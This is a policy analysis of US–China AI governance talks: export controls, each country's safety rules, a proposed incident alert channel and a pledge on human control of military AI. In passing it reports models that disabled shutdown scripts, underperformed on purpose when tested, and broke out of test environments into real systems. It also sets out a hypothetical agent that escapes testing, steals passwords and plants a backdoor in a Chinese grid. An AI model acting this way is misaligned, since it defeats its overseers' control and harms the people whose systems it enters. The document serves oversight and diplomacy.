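Procedurally, the two governments can keep AI talks separate from chip controls. In New York, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc calls the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Chips had also been largely absent from the May summit, partly because Beijing felt less urgency as its own industry grew, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). Xi still met Trump on the day the November rule took effect and called for cooperation on AI risks.

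Negotiators still have chips in mind when chips are off the agenda. Before the Shenzhen meeting, American officials said Trump would not raise a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, who had just resigned. A former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai expected it to be "in the room even if semiconductors aren't discussed" (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. This makes sense, since a Chinese official can check whether a shipment has arrived but not whether an American safety promise is sincere.

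How long the two governments can keep AI talks separate from export controls depends on what they want to agree on. They can warn each other of an incident or compare testing methods without discussing export licences. A limit on training compute would bring export controls into the talks, because each side would have to declare its chips, including those it rents abroad, and the United States would want to know how many Huawei makes. China would be very unlikely to tell the United States where its chips were while the United States was using such information to cut off the supply.

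The separation faces a test early in 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs until January 10. The deadline for existing data centres to get licences comes five weeks later. Bessent's department wrote the rule that set this deadline, and it also has to keep the AI dialogue going.

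## What rules does each country have, and why is there no common text?

Even if chips stay out of the talks, the two governments have little to base a common text on, because negotiators usually start from each side's domestic rules, and these barely overlap. American rules for frontier developers are mostly about hacking and catastrophes, while the Chinese rules with the most force are about the content AI services provide to the public.

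### A federal review that nobody has to join

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. On June 2, 2026, he signed a much narrower order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

The new order's review of models covers only hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their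 defences early. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit.

The review may be less voluntary than it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it "voluntary in form", and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) calls it only nominally voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export controls to cut off foreign access to Fable and Mythos. Developers would presumably take that into account when deciding whether to join the review.

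Outsiders cannot tell what the White House's AI framework requires because the details are secret. Officials finished it by their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether it would stop companies from sharing models with other governments.

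The order also puts the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of the new review, rather than CAISI, the government's main group of testers. They need only consult CAISI's parent agency. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear whether the review will connect with CAISI's testing agreements or run alongside them. The Treasury, Bessent's department, has a leading role in both the American review and the talks with China. If the two countries share testing methods, CAISI's published ones would be much easier to hand over than the classified tests that the Treasury helps to run.

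### California, New York and Illinois

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

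A company violates SB 53 if it fails to publish its framework, doesn't follow it, or makes misleading statements about the risks. The law sets no test or pass mark. This avoids some measurement problems, since the state doesn't need to know exactly how capable a model is, but it also lets a company choose undemanding standards for itself.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements for developers of the same size, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

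None of this gives Bessent much to offer Beijing. California's legislature can change SB 53 without his approval, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### China: registration, labels and advice

China also has no general AI law. Its central rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

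In 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, listed 31 kinds of harm for registration tests to cover, from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses all questions about a subject such as Chinese history.

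So China has a numerical pass mark for what a chatbot tells the public, but these rules contain none for hacking or biological weapons.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. The CAC enforces this, and *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that it has penalised apps including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI. A newer regulation covers AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships, and bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Providers need a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones, according to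 the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*.

Whether an American state law applies mostly depends on the model's size and its developer's revenue, while Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public. China's Interim Measures therefore don't cover a model used only in a company's own laboratory. California's law partly covers such models, because large developers must give state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from using them internally. This requirement might have covered the research prototype that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

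Each country's rules also do not cover most of the other's industry. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max with about 15% of the compute threshold in California's law. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so it has nothing to register there.

Official Chinese thinking about more extreme dangers appears mainly in a non-binding document, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the third version on September 14, 2026, having drafted it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) sets out four principles. The current version has a fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

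TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test and entered real systems to improve their scores. The last case sounds very much like OpenAI's in July. The framework also acknowledges weaknesses in open models' safeguards, which is notable because China's leading AI companies release open weights.

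TC260 published these warnings on the same day the Foreign Ministry rebuked Anthropic's Dario Amodei over an essay on AI safety (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The two messages are compatible, since Beijing can worry about the technology and also suspect an American company's motives.

It is harder to tell how high loss of control ranks among Beijing's worries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank called it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, however, the AI regulator was drawing attention to both loss of control and biological risks, according to a headline in the *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

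Chinese companies have also made safety commitments, though these carry no penalties. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance, which include testing models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the same text as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

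China may eventually pass an AI law. It revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI but created no new binding duties for developers, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes as part of a habit of adding AI to existing laws. In November 2026, Chinese officials described planned legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards that would cover AI from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, found no timetable.

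### Four questions

| | US executive order | US state laws | Binding Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers test before release? | nothing; they may offer models for classified hacking tests | California: catastrophic risks, by the developer's own method | public services: mainly content, against a national standard |
| Who sees the results? | the NSA and other federal agencies | the public, in summary | the regulator |
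| Which incidents must they report, and how fast? | none | California: critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; New York: 72 hours | unlawful output, promptly; serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours |
| What happens on a breach? | no penalty | fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and for a first violation in New York | warnings, fines or suspension of the service |

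China's four-hour deadline and California's longer one apply to different events, so the gap between them does not show that China is stricter. The Chinese deadline comes from general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, that require network operators to report serious attacks or failures. Operators of critical infrastructure have only one hour. If an AI agent broke into a network and did enough damage, the network's operator would have to report it, but the rules do not specifically require the agent's developer to report that it had escaped. TC260's guide to grading and handling AI incidents is also advisory.

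California puts the duty to report on the developer, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI could probably have argued that it had no duty to report. The German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among other models that have acted outside the intended scope of their safety tests. The kind of incident that made a US–China warning line seem urgent may therefore fall outside both countries' reporting rules.

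Even a report that California requires would go first to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office may pass it to the federal government, which would then have to decide whether to tell the Chinese government.

The two countries' rules are similar in some ways. In both, developers do most of the testing themselves, and the government puts growth first. TC260 calls promoting innovation the primary task, and the White House refuses to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. Both governments have also turned to export controls to deal with dangerous AI. The US applied them to Fable and Mythos, and China has proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software.

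China has no equivalent of the catastrophic-risk safety frameworks that California requires companies to publish, or of the audits coming in Illinois. But the CAC can order a company to suspend an AI service, which no US federal regulator can do. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that China should pass a law at least as strong as SB 53, partly because American leaders won't believe Chinese appeals for cooperation while Chinese companies are less open about safety than even xAI. This seems right about credibility, but Chinese officials could likewise ask why the US federal government leaves such rules to California.

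### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses the same word, *ānquán*, for safety and security. TC260 translates it as "security" in its own name, where it is part of "cybersecurity", and as "safety" in the title of its framework. English speakers in AI usually separate the two, using "safety" for accidents and models that behave badly and "security" for attacks and theft. The American order is entirely about security and never uses the word "safety".

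Under supply-chain *ānquán*, TC260 lists "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which an American negotiator would call a trade dispute. The American order similarly makes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries part of its AI security policy, and this would cover distillation by Chinese companies. Each government has therefore written one of its main grievances against the other into a document about the dangers of AI. American sales of more chips would count as a safety improvement under China's definition, while the American definition would treat a Chinese effort to stop companies from copying Claude as a security improvement.

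Censorship makes it harder for the two countries to agree on what "misuse" means. In the American order it would mean hacking, and in California's law mainly weapons and other means of mass harm. TC260 warns about those too, but also about attackers tricking a model into producing "illegal information", which in China includes political speech that the US Constitution protects. Xi may have been thinking only of terrorists and criminals when he suggested in September that the two countries work together against the misuse of AI. But if a treaty used the word without defining it, Beijing could still claim that a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square was a violation.

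The Chinese authorities put content control on the same list as genuine safety concerns. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the framework's second version kept the Communist Party's "unwavering" focus on content but also covered risks from open-source and reasoning models, as well as effects on the labour market. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An American safety researcher would readily agree about survival, but might ask whose stability the framework protects.

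"Controllable" can mean under Chinese control, as Kimmel warned, but TC260 also uses it in the engineering sense. It says that models that resist being switched off threaten both controllability and the ability to interrupt them. Negotiators could avoid some of the confusion by stating what they want to require, such as being able to stop a model at any time, instead of using the word "controllable".

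### Why other forums have not filled the gap

The two countries have supported the same texts before. In November 2023 both joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. None of these texts set a limit, a test or a deadline, which helps to explain why both countries could support them.

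Agreeing on even a general statement became harder after Trump returned to office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a general statement on AI and the United States refused. That September, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI.

The UN still held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and invited all 193 member states. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. A new 40-member scientific panel, led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report. The General Assembly had approved the panel's members in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

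American opposition only partly explains why the UN has produced no rules for frontier models. The panel's leaders deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The Dialogue is a place for discussion and currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Most member states also want something other than rules from it. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The governments' ranking is reasonable for a country with no frontier developer, which can hardly regulate one but may badly need computers and trained staff. Even with full American support, the UN might well have written a text about access to AI rather than rules for frontier models.

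That suits Beijing better than Washington. China wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards, as Lim puts it, and many developing countries welcome its offers to share the technology. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it plans to base in Shanghai, takes the same approach. TC260's 2024 framework called only for "open platforms" for international cooperation, while the 2026 version names WAICO as an authoritative one.

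In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Within about a month of that, 29 countries signed a Chinese text. Neither group seems likely to write rules for frontier models that both the United States and China would accept.

In Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes). He had earlier called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A more careful version of his objection is that a global rule could restrain American companies more than Chinese ones, because journalists, courts and whistleblowers would help hold American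 companies to it, while outsiders would struggle to check Chinese companies. This is a strong argument against a rule nobody can verify, but a weaker one against exchanging incident reports, which would restrain nobody.

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. The text includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have therefore promised to share warnings that Trump's executive order does not call for.

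## What do the alert channel and the pledge on military AI require?

Washington and Beijing have also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, but the agreement is a single sentence in the September texts. It requires only that the channel exist. Neither country has to send a warning, answer one or act on one, so they can break the promise only by never setting up the channel. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control.

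The presidents announced the channel before their officials had a procedure for it. A week after the September summit, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent was still going to propose one. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) adds that he assumed Beijing would agree because he thought it had suddenly recognized the dangers of its own open models. On November 10, he told an audience in New York that the governments were still establishing the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that his remarks gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

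### From an incident to a response

An alert is useful only if someone detects the incident, decides that it qualifies and gets permission to disclose it. The message then has to reach a person who understands it, and that person's government has to believe it and respond. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote down most of these steps for nuclear weapons. Their 1963 hotline memorandum described the cable route and the machines at each end, and required both governments to deliver messages promptly to their leaders. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 listed events that each side had to report. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) suggests both agreements as models for AI.

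| Step | US–Soviet agreements of 1963 and 1971 | AI incident channel, public statements to mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident | left to each side | nothing |
| Decide that it qualifies | an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems | "serious" incidents, with no definition |
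| Authorise disclosure | a standing duty to notify the other side immediately | nothing |
| Reach a competent counterpart | the hotline, with prompt delivery to the head of government | a direct line, with no named staff |
| Be believed | nothing | nothing |
| Respond | the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless | nothing |

The only public hint of a threshold for sending a warning comes from the New York talks in September. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that the American proposal covered AI incidents that could affect national security. The country sending the warning would have to judge whether an incident could affect the other country's security, about which it may know very little. For example, an American company that finds its agent on a Chinese server may not know whether the server belongs to a school or the army.

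An alert channel between the two capitals can't solve the problem of detection, because the developer will often know about an incident first and neither country's rules clearly require it to tell its own government. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. A Chinese ministry could easily have waited longer, since Australia is an American ally and OpenAI had no obvious reason to fear its reaction.

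Christopher LaRoche makes a similar complaint in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

### An American agent in a Chinese power company

Suppose an American company is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model escapes the test environment and, looking for anything that might help it finish the task, breaks into the network of an electricity company in Sichuan. It copies passwords, creates an administrator account and installs a small program that will let it back in.

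The Chinese defenders see an intruder coming from American servers, using a flaw that is new to them and preparing to come back. Spies preparing to sabotage a power grid in wartime would do the same. American officials have concluded that Chinese hackers found in American power and water systems were preparing for that kind of sabotage. The evidence that this intrusion was a botched test is in the company's records in the United States, which the defenders can't see.

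They may also have little time. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), security scholar Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University worries about defensive software that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country may mistake that response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands how the exchange began.

A useful first message from Washington would need to contain at least:

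- when the activity began, and which network addresses and accounts the agent used, so that the defenders can find it in their own records
- whether the agent has stopped, and how its developer knows
- what it read, copied or changed, including the program it left behind
- who was running it and why, with an assurance that no government agency ordered the intrusion
- what investigators don't yet know, and when they will write again

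The assurance is hard to give because an official at the Treasury or the State Department would not normally know about every secret operation of the National Security Agency. Someone would have to ask the agency before sending the assurance, which takes time, and a single false one could ruin the channel. Describing the flaw would give China a way into every system that still has it, including American ones, but leaving it out would keep the Chinese company exposed and make the message look evasive. Officials could ask the software's maker for a repair first and send China a temporary workaround, but they would need to have agreed on this approach before that Friday.

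Even a complete message might not persuade anyone, because "our agent escaped from a test" is just what a spy would like to be able to say. Suppose Chinese analysts are 80% sure that the intrusion was deliberate. If Washington would send the same message after an accident and after a failed spying operation, it carries no information and they should remain 80% sure. Now suppose that Washington would send it after 90% of accidents but after only 10% of spying operations. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to:

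(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

The numbers are invented, but they show that a warning is believable only if a spy would not want to send it. The addresses, accounts and leftover program meet that test fairly well, because they let the defenders lock the intruder out. A warning is more credible, as well as more useful, if it arrives quickly, before the defenders have noticed anything, because a spy who has already lost access gives up nothing by confessing.

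### Will anyone pick up?

The Washington–Moscow hotline carried at least one message of this kind. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft heading for the ship were going only to investigate, so Moscow did not have to guess their purpose. Ruhl lists later uses, including after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but warns that the evidence on hotlines is thin because most exchanges are classified and nobody can rerun a crisis without the line.

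The American record with Beijing is worse. The two governments set up a hotline between the capitals in 1998 and added a defence telephone link in 2008. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recount that American calls on the 1998 hotline went unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The Belgrade case is more discouraging for the Sichuan scenario, because Beijing did not take the call even though American aircraft had dropped the bombs and Washington said the bombing was a mistake.

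After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States. It never formally suspended the defence link, but Karson and Koh think the cancellations made the link effectively unusable. That week China also suspended talks on climate change, drugs and other civilian subjects. China evidently saw contact as something it could withhold to show displeasure.

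The balloon incident of February 2023 tested first whether Washington would believe Beijing's message, and then whether Beijing would take a call. Beijing said the balloon over the United States was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course. This was the message of the Sichuan scenario with the countries reversed, and Washington did not believe it. After an American fighter shot the balloon down, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for one. Better equipment would not have helped, because the line was already working.

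Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, blames China's slow replies on its rigid hierarchy. She says no Chinese official wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". The defence link is also slow because callers must give 48 hours' notice. An AI agent could break into a system and finish its work long before the two sides spoke.

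The defence link has one reported success. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese armed forces feared a surprise attack and, according to Ruhl, reportedly used the link to reassure them. Beijing had good reason to listen and no public insult to answer. A call about an AI accident might also work if Washington made it before the news became public. If Chinese television had already shown a city without power and blamed American hackers, Beijing would probably refuse to talk, as it did over the balloon.

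### Who should run the line, and for what

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published the most detailed of these designs after the Beijing summit in May. They want a voluntary channel that carries only technical facts and doesn't try to settle blame. The State Department would run the American side with CAISI, which tests AI models for the government. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the country's internet regulator, which has technical expertise and is close to senior leaders. The two sides would also exchange routine messages between emergencies, much as the operators of the Washington–Moscow line sent test messages every hour. This is sensible because if one side stopped responding, the other could find out before a crisis.

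They prefer civilian hosts because politics can disrupt military contacts especially easily. The events of 2022 only partly support this, since climate talks were disrupted along with military ones. The stronger reason is that a duty officer in a command centre may know how to report a missile launch but not how to tell whether an AI agent has stopped copying itself.

Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This threshold would be too high for the Sichuan case, because an agent that has copied some passwords has not yet endangered anyone. By the time it had, it would be too late to send the early message that would have been most believable. Karson and Koh would also use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state. That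 makes sense for the sender, but the receiver cannot know whether the act was hostile until the message arrives. A lower threshold for intrusions into foreign networks would deal with both problems, but it would mean more messages. The 1971 agreement had a similar rule, which covered incidents whose cause was still unknown.

Jiang proposes a separate hotline for the armed forces to use in AI incidents. It would let one government tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The hotline would be better suited to a malfunctioning drone in the South China Sea than to a company's runaway agent. It would depend on the kind of contact that Beijing has cut before, but the two presidents agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that work could include the hotline.

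Ruhl thinks the governments could use either a dedicated line or the existing ones, and suggests adding an agreement on what they should report, which could include advance notice of major AI training runs and of new military systems that use AI. That would turn a crisis line into something close to a disclosure treaty, which seems out of reach for now. A government that announces a training run shows its rival where the frontier is heading. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

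A two-page agreement could supply most of what the alert channel lacks: a list of reportable events, a standard form, and a duty officer on each side who may acknowledge a message without asking permission. Neither side would have to reveal a model's weights or slow down its laboratories. The duty officer would be the main concession for Beijing, because the Chinese system is designed to prevent junior officials from answering on their own.

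### What the military pledge would forbid

The pledge on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen is supported by even less text than the alert channel. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Bessent worded the pledge in three ways that, taken literally, imply quite different rules.

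| Case | A human involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy for "major military actions" | No major operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile by itself | forbidden | allowed, because the action is small | allowed |
| A commander sends out drones that then choose their own targets | forbidden | unclear | allowed |
| Defensive software shuts down an enemy's power grid by itself | forbidden | forbidden, if this counts as a major military action | forbidden, if this counts as a major operation |
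| An officer approves a long list of AI-chosen targets in a few minutes | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The Lima statement of 2024 is stricter about human control but covers none of these cases, since it is only about nuclear weapons.

The word "launched" may matter as much as "major". A commander who starts an operation has launched it, whatever the machines decide during the following week. A "major" action could be one that causes many casualties, one that crosses a border or one that could start a war. These definitions give different answers in the most worrying cases. For example, a cyberattack on a nuclear command network might kill nobody and still bring both countries close to war.

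Human involvement is also an easy standard to meet. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender before approving a strike. Israel's army disputed the account. At that speed, an officer could approve about 180 targets an hour, and a human would still be involved in every decision.

The pledge seems to affect military competition, although Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. Lonergan lists what armed forces hope to gain from AI, including faster intelligence analysis, targeting and command. They lose some of that gain if a person has to study each recommendation, and keep all of it only if the person approves whatever the system recommends. An army that suspects its rival of skipping the review will be tempted to skip it too.

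### Would either army have to change anything?

The pledge on military AI probably doesn't require either country to change its practice, unless the broadest wording, that a human must be involved in any military decision, is the real one. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It permits weapons that select and attack targets on their own, usually after a review by senior officials, and exempts some defensive systems from that review. For decades, American warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Chinese warships carry similar ones. Under the broadest wording, both navies would have to turn off the automatic mode.

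China has published no equivalent of the American directive. The nearest thing is its position at UN talks on autonomous weapons, where it has called a weapon unacceptable only if it meets five conditions at once: it is lethal, works without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that a person can switch off would therefore not count as unacceptable. In public, China's diplomats sound more supportive of limits. A Chinese position paper from 2021, which Lonergan quotes, warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", and China's disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.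 These statements are consistent with a policy of building such weapons while keeping a person involved at some stage of their use.

American policy on nuclear weapons already went further than the Lima sentence when Biden and Xi agreed on it. Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. The Lima sentence covers the decision but not the information behind it. This gap matters especially for China, which promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Its leaders would fire only after learning that an attack had begun, so their decision could rest on a faulty warning. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whom AsiaOne cites, found in February that both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, which would not break the Lima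 promise.

Wider forums have not produced a definition that the two countries could borrow, and the two countries' support for those forums' statements has declined. In 2023 both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more specific "blueprint" and China did not. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, neither signed the summit's document, though 35 of the 85 countries present did.

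In November 2025, 156 countries backed a General Assembly committee's resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States voted against it, after supporting earlier versions, and China abstained. The two presidents may find a private understanding easier to accept than a text that 150 other governments helped write, but it leaves them without agreed wording.

They would also have to decide who should draft the wording. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry handles AI, along with nuclear weapons and missiles. AsiaOne points out that Washington has no single counterpart to that department.

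### How would anyone notice a breach?

A missile looks the same on radar whether a person or a program chose its target. The proof that a person approved the target is in the attacker's records, which the other side will not see. An army that wanted to cheat could also have an officer sign every order in advance.

Some evidence might still emerge. Engineers who captured a drone could examine whether its software picks targets without a radio link, although they would not learn who had sent it. A counterattack that began a tenth of a second after an intrusion could not have waited for anyone's approval, but a commander might have authorised the software a month earlier to strike back. The pledge does not specify whether that counts as human involvement. Jiang proposes that the two countries agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify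 very different levels of autonomy. A useful definition would need to cover what the person knows, how long they have to decide and whether they can refuse. It would not let either side inspect the other's command posts, but it would let diplomats ask more exact questions than whether a human was involved.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, the other scholar in AsiaOne's account, proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This rule is narrower than the Shenzhen pledge and much clearer, because it names the targets it covers and needs no definition of "major". An attack would at least leave traces in the victim's network, but the victim could not tell from them whether a person had ordered it. Neither government has publicly endorsed her proposal or Jiang's.

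Her rule could also give an officer drafting an incident message a reason to delay it or to claim falsely that a human had been in charge. In the Sichuan scenario, Washington's best defence is that no human ordered the intrusion. But if the agent belonged to the armed forces and had shut down the grid, Washington would be admitting that a machine had attacked on its own, which the rule forbids. The two governments could remove the reason to delay or lie by agreeing that an accident reported promptly and honestly does not count as a violation.

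## Should the two governments seek a treaty, parallel steps or only talks?

Some American analysts think that even writing rules this exact would go too far. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the United States to talk but sign nothing. It supports hotlines and voluntary norms because they don't limit American companies. It argues that a binding limit would hurt whichever country honoured it, because nobody could tell a compliant AI programme from a cheating one. A rival could leave openly, as Japan left the naval treaties between the world wars, or stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did after signing the ban on biological weapons.

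### What happened to earlier limits

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with less for France and Italy. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so nobody could hide a large fleet. But rivals could not determine a ship's weight by looking at it, and some navies built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed. The treaty also set no limit on the number of cruisers, so navies competed by building more of them. Japan resented its lower ratio, gave notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits two years later.

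R Street argues that the other navies had by then organised themselves around limits that Japan no longer accepted. That is partly right, but the American navy was also small because Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaty permitted. A large AI data centre, like a shipyard, is slow to build and hard to hide, but the computation inside it, like a ship's true weight, is hard to check from outside. The treaty's two-year notice period for withdrawal would suit AI badly, since published estimates put the American lead at a year or less.

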